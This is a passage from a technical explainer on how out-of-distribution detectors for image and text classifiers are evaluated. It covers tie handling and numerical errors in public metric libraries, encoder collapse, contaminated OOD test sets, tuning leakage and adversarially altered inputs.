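A detector that rejects every input is perfect if judged by FPR alone, because it accepts no attacks. One that accepts every input has a perfect TPR, so it satisfies the conformal guarantee of accepting at least 95% of ID inputs.

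On data that are 99% ID, accept-all is 99% accurate. The detector in the earlier deployment example, which caught 73 of 100 OOD inputs, was 94.8% accurate on the same mix. A detector that rejects 5% of ID inputs can't match accept-all here, because its accuracy would be only 95.05% even if it caught every OOD input.

### Fixing the TPR, and how ties undo it

FPR95 avoids most of these misleading results because it fixes the share of ID inputs that the detector must accept at 95%. A detector that rejects everything gives every input the same score, so any threshold that accepts at least 95% of ID inputs also accepts every OOD input. A random score has an FPR95 of about 95%. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, gives the same figure for an uninformative detector, although it treats anomalies as the positive class.

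Measuring the FPR at 95% TPR works only if some threshold accepts about 95% of ID inputs. A constant score has no such threshold, because every threshold either rejects all inputs, making the TPR and FPR both 0, or accepts them all, making both 100%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) gives a strict definition that covers this case. It defines τ as the lowest value with at least 95% of ID scores at or below it, and FPR95 as the share of OOD scores at or below τ. Under this definition, a constant score has an FPR95 of 100%.

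Drawing a straight line between the two operating points gives 95% instead, which is the FPR of a detector that accepts each tied input with 95% probability. A detector with a fixed rule can't achieve this FPR, so the strict value describes most real systems better.

If every score equals the threshold τ, the rule s ≤ τ accepts every input and the rule s < τ rejects every input. Code that used ≤ for ID inputs and < for OOD inputs would therefore report a perfect FPR95 of 0% for a constant score.

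Ties can also affect only part of the data. Suppose 91% of ID inputs have distinct low scores, and the other 9% have exactly the same high score as every OOD input. The detector can accept 91% of ID inputs and no OOD inputs, or it can accept everything. It has to accept everything to reach 95% of ID inputs, so the strict FPR95 is 100%. Interpolating between the two options gives 44%.

### What public metric code does

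detectors and pytorch-ood both use the first operating point with a TPR of at least 95%. The interpolating version is still in the detectors source file, but only as a commented-out line. The documentation of probly, another Python library, describes the same rule and says that the function raises an error if no threshold reaches the target.

torch-uncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.classification.fpr* and *metric_utils.py*, a script on GitHub, use the operating point whose TPR is closest to 95%, even if it is lower. In the partly tied example, 91% is closer to 95% than 100% is, so they would print an FPR95 of 0%.

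For a constant score, these two programs print 100% only because of how they break a tie. Both add an impossible point, with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0%, to the end of their list of candidates. Its TPR is as close to 95% as that of the accept-all point, and the search returns accept-all because it comes first in the list.

Vector Institute's *gram ood detection* removes tied inputs one at a time, starting with the in-distribution ones. A detector that gives every input the same score therefore gets an AUROC of 0%, the same as one whose ranking is completely reversed.

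The table shows the FPR95, in per cent, that each program's rule gives. Because pytorch-ood and torch-uncertainty treat OOD inputs as positive, the two groups are swapped for them in the partly tied example.

| Code | Operating point | Constant score | Partly tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| detectors, pytorch-ood | First with TPR ≥ 95% | 100 | 100 |
| torch-uncertainty, *metric_utils.py* | Closest to 95% | 100 | 0 |
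| Vector Institute | Closest to 95%, splitting ties | 100 | 100 |

Ties also distort AUPR. The detectors and pytorch-ood libraries join the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines and always include a point with recall 0 and precision 1. A constant score therefore gets an AUPR-Out of 75% instead of 50% on balanced data, and 50.5% instead of 1% on data that are 99% ID.

The AUPR-Out function in detectors has a more serious problem. It treats OOD inputs as the positive class but doesn't negate the scores, so it ranks the most normal inputs first. On balanced data, a perfect detector gets 30.7%, less than half of what a detector gets if it gives every input the same score. The same kind of sign error would explain the strange AUPR-Out values in the 2018 study of the rate.

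None of the five source files has its own check for individual scores that are NaN ("not a number", the floating-point value for an undefined result). pytorch-ood raises an error if the test data lack ID or OOD inputs altogether, and torch-uncertainty returns NaN if there are no OOD inputs. pytorch-ood can also create NaN scores itself, because it divides zero by zero when it rescales a constant score for the AUTC.

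If a score s is NaN, both s > τ and s ≤ τ are false. A detector that rejects inputs when s > τ therefore accepts an input with an undefined score, while a detector that accepts inputs when s ≤ τ rejects it. Dropping these inputs from a test hides this difference. Suppose 40 of 100 OOD inputs have undefined scores and the detector rejects the other 60. If the 40 are dropped, the measured FPR is 0%, but under the rule "reject if s > τ" the real FPR is 40%.

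### An AUROC that gives no credit for ties

Giving ties half credit is reasonable when AUROC measures an average ranking, but it can make a guarantee meaningless. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) trained classifiers to have provably low confidence on OOD images, even after an attacker changes every pixel by up to a set amount. It computed an upper bound on the confidence that any such change could produce for each OOD image, and used this bound in place of the image's actual confidence to calculate the guaranteed AUROC.

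A classifier that gives every image the same uniform prediction is useless for detection, but it has a guaranteed AUROC of 50% because every pair is tied. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider one version of their method the best compromise for CIFAR-10, yet its guaranteed AUROC against CIFAR-100 is lower, at 42.3%.

Rounding can produce a similar result. Suppose that 90% of ID images have a confidence of exactly 1 and that the upper bound for every OOD image is also 1. The guaranteed AUROC is then at least 45%, even though no ID-OOD pair is guaranteed to be in the right order.

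Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore define a conservative AUROC, which counts only pairs that are strictly in the right order. With higher scores meaning more unusual, it is

cAUROC = P(s_OOD > s_ID).

A constant score has a conservative AUROC of 0%. In the partly tied example, the ordinary AUROC is 95.5% and the conservative one is 91%. The difference is always half the share of tied pairs, so reporting both shows how common ties are. The two were equal in all the results that Bitterwolf and colleagues published.

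Negating a score turns an ordinary AUROC of 8% into 92%. The conservative AUROC doesn't always behave this way, since a constant score gets 0% whether or not it is negated. A conservative AUROC near 0% could therefore mean that the ranking is reversed, which negating the score would fix, or that there is no ranking at all. The Vector Institute code computes this conservative value but labels it AUROC.

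### How a trained model gets there

Training can accidentally produce a constant score. The simplest case is an encoder that ignores its input. If e(z|x) is the same distribution for every x and the marginal matches it, the rate is 0 for every input.

*Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019) studies when such an encoder is the best solution to the training objective. A code can't hold more information about the label than about the input, so I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;X). Hence

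I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X) ≤ (1 − β) I(Z;X).

If β is 1 or more, the right-hand side is at most zero, and an encoder that ignores its input achieves zero. A useful code therefore requires β below 1. The limit is lower when the input doesn't fully determine the label. Fischer notes that the ratio I(Z;Y)/I(Z;X) has a maximum for each dataset, which is 1 only when each input has one definite label. If the maximum is 0.6, an encoder that ignores its input is optimal for any β of 0.6 or more.

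In the extreme case, Fischer replaced the Fashion-MNIST labels with random ones. The VIB and CEB models with ρ below 6 (β above about 0.0025) learned nothing in 100 epochs, while the deterministic classifiers began to memorise the labels after about 40. It is good for a classifier not to memorise random labels, but if the encoder's output doesn't depend on the image, its rate can't be used to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

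The rates of a collapsed encoder are rarely all exactly 0. The heavily compressed MNIST model described earlier, for example, had an average rate of 0.0004 nats. Sampling noise and rounding can order such tiny rates randomly, so the FPR95 may be about 95% instead of 100%.

Training a classifier to be uncertain about OOD images can cause a similar collapse. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that their OOD loss overwhelmed the classification loss if they added it at full strength from the start. The network then gave uniform predictions for every input and never recovered. They avoided this by gradually increasing the weight of the OOD loss.

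A good score can also become constant after the model has computed it. According to Lightning AI's documentation, the AUROC function in its torchmetrics library treats scores outside 0 to 1 as logits and applies the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), to each one. This preserves their order in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the sigmoid of every score above about 16.64 rounds to exactly 1. In 64-bit arithmetic the same happens above about 36.74.

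In the bug report zbingsong (2024), in *[Bug] torchmetrics.functional.classification.binary_auroc gives wrong results when logits are large*, `binary_auroc` returned an AUROC of 0.5 for 15 scores between 97 and 100. The correct value was 0.9286.

pytorch-ood passes its scores to torchmetrics without rescaling them, so this affects rates and likelihoods. With Glow's scores in bits per dimension, the AUROC would show the reversal between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In nats per image, the average scores are about 7,380 for CIFAR-10 and 5,090 for SVHN, so the scores would all become 1 and the AUROC would be 50%. Replacing the scores with their ranks, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, avoids the problem.

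A detector can also accept everything because of infinite rates. The function for Gaussian KL divergence in mlnext, a Python library, computes e raised to the log-variance. In 32-bit arithmetic the result is infinite once the log-variance exceeds about 88.7. An infinite rate is above any finite threshold, so the detector still rejects OOD inputs with infinite rates. But if more than 5% of the held-out ID inputs have infinite rates, the 95th-percentile threshold is infinite too, and the detector accepts everything.

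Fischer found almost no numerical instability with VIB and CEB. Their encoders add noise to the code, which avoids the infinite mutual information that a deterministic encoder can have.

Even with a good score, a detector can reject nearly every input if its threshold was set on different data. Suppose ID scores at one hospital follow a standard Gaussian, and the threshold is set at 1.64 to reject the highest 5%. If a new scanner raises every score by 4, the same threshold rejects 99% of valid scans.

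FPR95 and AUROC wouldn't reveal this. If the new scanner raises OOD scores by 4 as well, both measures stay the same as on the old scanner, because neither depends on the threshold in use.

### Accuracy after rejection

Tests with adversarial inputs are especially easy to pass by rejecting too much. A detector that rejects every input stops every attack, and one that rejects most inputs stops most attacks. Results on attacks should therefore appear alongside the share of clean inputs that the detector accepts and the classifier labels correctly.

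If a classifier has 92.8% accuracy, like the 2018 VIB, its accuracy after rejection stays at 92.8% when the detector accepts every input and falls to 0% when it rejects every input. If the detector rejects 5% of clean inputs, accuracy is between 87.8% and 92.8%, depending on how many of the rejected inputs the classifier would have got wrong.

This number is needed even when accuracy before rejection is known. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 classifier with their guarantee applied to all the OOD training images. Its accuracy was about 90%, the same as an ordinary classifier's, but its AUROC against unaltered CIFAR-100 images was 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for the ordinary classifier. Some of the OOD training images contained CIFAR-10 classes, so the training also lowered the classifier's confidence on many ID images. A threshold strict enough to stop attacks would reject many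 of those images, even though the classifier labels them correctly.

Accuracy among accepted inputs isn't enough either, because a detector can raise it by accepting only the easiest ones. Gogulapati reports it together with the share of inputs accepted. With a threshold on entropy, the CIFAR-10 classifier accepted 84.8% of test images and classified 97.95% of those correctly. But accuracy after rejection, the share of all test images that were both accepted and classified correctly, was only 83.1%, compared with 92.9% without a detector. The threshold rejected 534 misclassified images and 984 correctly classified ones.

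The same study also produced real reject-all detectors. Gogulapati chose thresholds that statistically guaranteed an error rate of at most 5% among accepted images. With only 250 images for calibration, two of the five scores had no threshold that met this condition, so the procedure accepted nothing for those scores. Gogulapati lists the error rate there as undefined, because reporting zero would make a detector that accepts nothing look perfect.

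A score that is constant only near each OOD input can also make a detector look robust. Many attacks follow the gradient of the score, which is zero where the score is constant, so the attack has no direction to follow. Bitterwolf and colleagues found zero gradients around most OOD images for their MNIST classifiers.

They therefore started some attacks from images with increased contrast, and others from the altered images that had worked best against other classifiers. Without the second group, one of the competing methods would have looked much more robust than it was, so a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness unless the attacker has tried several starting points.

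### Checks before trusting a result

- Plot a histogram of the ID and OOD scores in their original units. A tall spike suggests ties, and a total range of a thousandth of a nat suggests a collapsed encoder.
- Count the distinct, infinite and undefined scores, both before and after any rescaling. A thousand different photographs should rarely share ten values.
- Report the share of inputs accepted on every test set, at the threshold that the detector will actually use. Include clean ID inputs from each new source.
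- Run the metric code on a constant score, a random score and a perfect one. The AUROC should be 50%, about 50% and 100%, and the FPR95 should be 100%, about 95% and 0%.

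## Choosing the test inputs

An FPR95 or an AUROC measures how well a score separates one pair of datasets. The ID set fixes the threshold, but the share of OOD inputs below it depends on which OOD inputs the tester chose. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large ImageNet classifier, against 15 OOD sets. For each of seven of these sets, the table gives the lowest FPR95 and the highest AUROC, in per cent, that any detector reached.

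| OOD set | Contents | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | Plant species | 1.2 | 99.8 |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs | 5.8 | 98.8 |
| NINCO | 64 hand-checked classes | 16.9 | 96.7 |
| Textures | Patterned surfaces and objects | 21.2 | 94.1 |
| SSB-hard | Classes similar to ImageNet's | 33.1 | 92.7 |
| IN1k-OOD | 1,000 classes from a larger version of ImageNet | 48.2 | 83.3 |
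| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Mislabelled images from ImageNet itself | 65.0 | 84.2 |

With the same classifier, the share of OOD images wrongly accepted ranges from about one in 80 to two in three, depending on the test set. Each figure is for the best detector on that set, and the best detector varied between sets, so no single detector would match all these figures.

### From noise to closely related classes

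Noise is the easiest test set to make and should be the easiest to detect, but a detector that handles photographs well can still fail on it. Fischer's over-compressed VIB₀, for example, accepted far more noise images than digits. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) built a set of "unit tests", simple artificial images that test for particular weaknesses, such as in the response to a camera failure. Surprisingly many detectors did poorly on them, especially methods that worked well on natural images.

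Photographs from another dataset usually differ from ID images in more than their subject, for example in resolution, cropping or file compression, and a detector can score well by picking up those differences alone. Zhang and colleagues left two popular sets of resized images out of OpenOOD v1.5 because obvious artefacts make them trivial to detect. *DAVIS* (2026) still used one of them, a resized version of the LSUN scenes, as a test set.

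Closely related classes from the same source remove most of these clues. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests leaving one or more classes out of training and using them as the OOD set. But this makes the classification problem smaller. If six classes of CIFAR-10 are ID and the other four are OOD, we learn little from the test about a classifier with a thousand classes. OpenOOD instead pairs CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, since both come from the same larger collection of small photographs.

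The same progression exists for text. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026) tests on held-out classes from a familiar category, then classes from other categories, then other datasets, and finally gibberish.

A blurred photograph or a drawing of a dog is harder to label as in-distribution or out-of-distribution, because the class is familiar and only the conditions have changed. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject such inputs.

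### Near and far sets in OpenOOD

OpenOOD fixes the datasets and software for comparing detectors. According to OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), test setups had been so inconsistent that nobody could tell which methods really worked. OpenOOD's near sets for CIFAR-10 are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and its far sets contain digits, textures and scenes. Zhang and colleagues report these near / far AUROCs, in per cent:

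| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| KNN | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 78.2 / 95.7 |

On ImageNet-1K, ASH scores 17.6 points lower on the near sets than on the far ones, and KNN scores 19.1 points lower. ASH is the best of the four methods on ImageNet-1K but the worst on CIFAR-10, so a ranking from one ID set may not hold on another.

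The ImageNet gap comes partly from how the OOD sets were grouped. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that it is hard to say which other classes are "near", so Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet sets by how well existing detectors did on them. They grouped the CIFAR sets by image content, and there the gap is smaller. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the top probability even does slightly better on the near sets than on the far ones.

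Newer detectors' results still depend heavily on the test inputs. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, its detector had an AUROC of 100.0% and an FPR95 of 0.0% on MNIST digits, compared with 91.8% and 37.3% on CIFAR-100. With ImageNet as the ID data, AUROC was 96.7% and FPR95 was 18.2% on Textures, compared with 84.2% and 60.9% on NINCO.

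### Familiar objects in OOD test sets

Some of the difficulty comes from errors in the test sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet. Objects from ImageNet classes appeared in 59.5% of the sampled images from Places, 57.0% from Species, 41.6% from SSB-hard, 25.6% from Textures and 2.5% from iNaturalist plants.

Some classes overlap, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other overlaps are incidental, as when an image from the "striped" class of Textures shows a zebra.

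A detector that accepts the zebra is right, but the test counts a false positive. Let c be the share of images with ID objects, a the share of those that the detector accepts, and f its FPR on the genuinely OOD images. Then

measured FPR = (1 − c)·f + c·a.

A perfect detector has f = 0. If it accepts 95% of the images with ID objects, its measured FPR on Species is 54%.

Contamination can also reverse a ranking. Suppose half the images in an OOD test set contain ID objects, often small or in the background. A strong detector accepts 10% of the genuine OOD images and 95% of the contaminated ones, so its measured FPR is 52.5%. A weak detector accepts 30% of the genuine OOD images but misses many of the ID objects and accepts only 50% of the contaminated images. Its measured FPR is 40%, so it ranks above the strong detector.

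Bitterwolf and colleagues found an effect in this direction when they removed the contaminated images. With a vision transformer on Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for the top probability and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. On Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's "false positives" contained ID objects.

Real detectors, however, don't accept every contaminated image. The lowest FPR95 for EVA02-L on Places was 25.3%, so even if every image the detector accepted contained an ID object, it would have accepted only about 43% of the images that contain one. Choosing the detector with the lowest FPR95 on Places may therefore favour one that misses ID objects.

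Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested EVA02-L on the pooled cleaned samples from 11 of these sets, and the best FPR95 was 12.2%. The best figures on the 11 original sets average roughly 20% when weighted to match the pool, which draws more images from the cleaner sets.

SSB-hard is one of OpenOOD's two near sets for ImageNet, so contamination probably explains part of the low near-OOD scores. The other near set is NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which Bitterwolf and colleagues built to avoid contamination. They chose 64 classes, checked each against the definitions of the ImageNet classes, and then inspected every image. They dropped any image that was doubtful or in which an ID object was even partly visible.

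NINCO's classes are varied and difficult by design, because nobody can draw a random sample of everything a classifier might meet. An FPR95 on NINCO is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't estimate how many OOD inputs a deployed detector would accept.

### Foreign objects in the ID test set

The ImageNet validation set, which supplies the ID inputs in these tests, has the opposite fault, since some of its images are OOD. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 images and left 2,597 without an ImageNet class. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two annotators examine each of these, with a third joining for disputed cases. Of these images, 655 showed an identifiable object from outside ImageNet's classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb that was labelled "electric ray". Another 962 contained an ImageNet object, and the other 980 remained ambiguous.

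The 655 images make ordinary ImageNet tests slightly understate the performance of good detectors. To reach a TPR of 95%, a detector that correctly rejects all 655 must accept 47,500 of the 49,345 real ID images, or 96.3%. That requires a higher threshold, which can let in more OOD images.

The 655 images are a very hard OOD set because they come from the same source as the ID images and people had already mistaken them for ImageNet classes. The FPR95 on them is 65.0%, with a 95% interval of about ±3.7 points because the set is small. Even the low end of that interval is far above the 48.2% on IN1k-OOD. But most OOD inputs in use are likely to be easier than images selected this way, so 65.0% is no more typical than the 1.2% on plants.

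### Tuning, thresholds and averages

A clean test set can still give a misleading result if the tester also used it to choose the detector's settings, such as ODIN's temperature. According to Zhang and colleagues, the settings in the original ODIN and Mahalanobis papers were chosen using the OOD test data. In OpenOOD, which tunes on separate data, ODIN's AUROCs for CIFAR-10 were 82.9% on near-OOD inputs and 88.0% on far-OOD inputs, both lower than the AUROCs from using the plain top probability. OpenOOD's networks and datasets also differ from the original ones, so the tuning may not explain all of the change in ODIN's results.

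Rozumnyi and colleagues measured how much knowledge of the test set can improve detection. SigLIP2, a model that matches images with text, had an FPR95 of 71.8% on their images with its best ordinary score. When they gave it the names of the 522 OOD classes to compare against, FPR95 fell to 6.0%. They present this as a lower bound, not a detector, since a real user wouldn't know the names. With names that a language model generated from the ImageNet classes alone, FPR95 was 51.3%.

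Choosing a separate threshold for each OOD set also uses information that a deployed detector lacks. Suppose ID scores follow a standard Gaussian, and two OOD sets have the same spread but means of 4 and 1. The best thresholds are then 2 and 0.5, with error rates of 2.3% and 30.9%. No single threshold achieves both error rates. With a threshold of 2, the detector accepts 84% of the second OOD set, and with a threshold of 0.5, it rejects 31% of ID inputs. A threshold set using held-out ID inputs avoids this problem because it is the same for every OOD set.

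An average over OOD sets can hide a serious failure on one of them. Over Fischer's four OOD sets, VIB₀ had an average FPR95 of about 28%, against 44% for the deterministic classifier. By that measure it was clearly the better detector, but it accepted four-fifths of the noise images. The average also depends on which sets are included, and adding another easy one lowers it. Papers should therefore report each OOD set separately and make the worst result easy to find.

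### Tuning on one OOD set and testing on another

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test with three datasets:

1. Train the model on the ID data.
2. Choose the threshold and any other settings that best separate held-out ID inputs from one OOD set.
3. Measure accuracy on new ID inputs and a different OOD set, in equal numbers.
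4. Repeat with other combinations of datasets and average the results.

They ran each method on 308 such combinations. An ordinary classifier trained to tell the ID set from the first OOD set failed most clearly. It was almost perfect on new images from those two sets, but it averaged 68% accuracy when the OOD images came from a third set, where guessing would give 50%. In general, the more freedom a method had to fit the first OOD set, the more a two-dataset test overstated its accuracy. ODIN did best on the more complex images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%.

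The likelihood of PixelCNN++ did surprisingly badly, sometimes worse than guessing. Shafaei and colleagues suspect that the model's estimates are unreliable far from the training data. The reversal on simple images probably contributed, because a likelihood threshold that separates CIFAR-10 from noise accepts nearly all images of house numbers.

OpenOOD v1.5 adopted a milder version of this design, tuning on OOD images whose classes don't appear in the OOD test sets. The tuning images are 1,000 images from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O for ImageNet. But the rest of Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O serve as test sets, so the tuning images still resemble some of the test images.

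Results can depend on how closely the test inputs resemble the OOD images used in training. Outlier exposure, which also trains the classifier on OOD images, used images similar to Tiny ImageNet. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, it raised AUROC over the plain top probability by 8.0 points on the near sets, which include Tiny ImageNet, and by 3.7 points on the far sets.

Recent papers differ in whether they use OOD data for tuning. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) tunes each method separately for natural, medical and industrial images, using the official OOD validation sets where they exist. *DAVIS* uses no OOD validation set, which is stricter and closer to the situation of a user who has only ID data. Even then, researchers who check results on the same public test sets while designing a method can fit the design to those sets without tuning any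 parameters on them.

### Whether to accept familiar classes under new conditions

Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector should accept a blurred photograph of a dog if "dog" is one of the classifier's labels. A person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call it unknown, and rejecting it discards an answer that may be right. Their "full-spectrum" tests therefore expand the ID set with damaged photographs, images in other styles such as drawings, and a newly collected version of ImageNet.

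Most detectors did worse in this setting, with near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet falling by more than 10 points. When the top probability was used as the score, AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on the near sets and from 85.2% to 72.3% on the far ones. A method that first sorts classes into broader groups had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

But the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% on the ordinary ID images to 54.4% on the enlarged set, so a detector that accepted every image in that set would let through wrong answers for 46% of them. In their EEG study, Bomatter and Gouk aimed to reject recordings with the wrong sampling rate because the classifier did so badly on them.

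OpenOOD's formal definition is also hard to reconcile with the full-spectrum rule. Under that definition, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the ID distribution has almost none. Heavily blurred photographs are therefore OOD if the ID source never produces them, regardless of what they show.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, argue that a detector should accept an input if the classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise, whether or not the conditions have changed. This can change the ranking of detectors. With a ResNet-50 and all ImageNet validation images as ID, the top probability had an FPR95 27.5 points worse than GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients. When only correctly classified images counted as ID, the top probability was 16.6 points better. Misclassified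 images tend to have low confidence, so a detector that has to accept them needs a lenient threshold, which lets in more OOD images.

Counting only correctly classified inputs as in-distribution (ID) matches what most users want from a detector, but it mixes error detection with OOD detection. The ID set also changes with the classifier, so a weak classifier may get an easier test. If a classifier is 76% accurate, accepting 95% of the inputs it classifies correctly can mean accepting only 72% of all inputs from the training distribution.

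Whether changed inputs count as OOD or ID can determine whether a detector passes a test. A diffusion model on ResNet-50 features separated damaged CIFAR-10 images from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 98.1%. That result is excellent if the damaged images count as OOD, but if they count as ID, the detector is wrongly rejecting most of them. The same question applies to the mirrored clothes used to test the information rate. Testers should therefore decide in advance which changed inputs count as OOD, and report the share accepted separately for those the classifier labels correctly and those it doesn't.

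### Deliberately altered inputs

These test sets don't measure how well a detector handles inputs that someone has altered to get past it, so that requires a separate worst-case test. In their 2020 study of guaranteed detection, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC against CIFAR-100 fell from 84.3% to 13.0% in the worst case they could find. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC on unaltered images to 92.4%, but the worst case was 11.0%, so a better result on unaltered images doesn't imply more resistance to altered ones. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) examined 16 detectors from OpenOOD, whose standard benchmarks leave out such altered inputs, and rated two partly robust and none fully robust.
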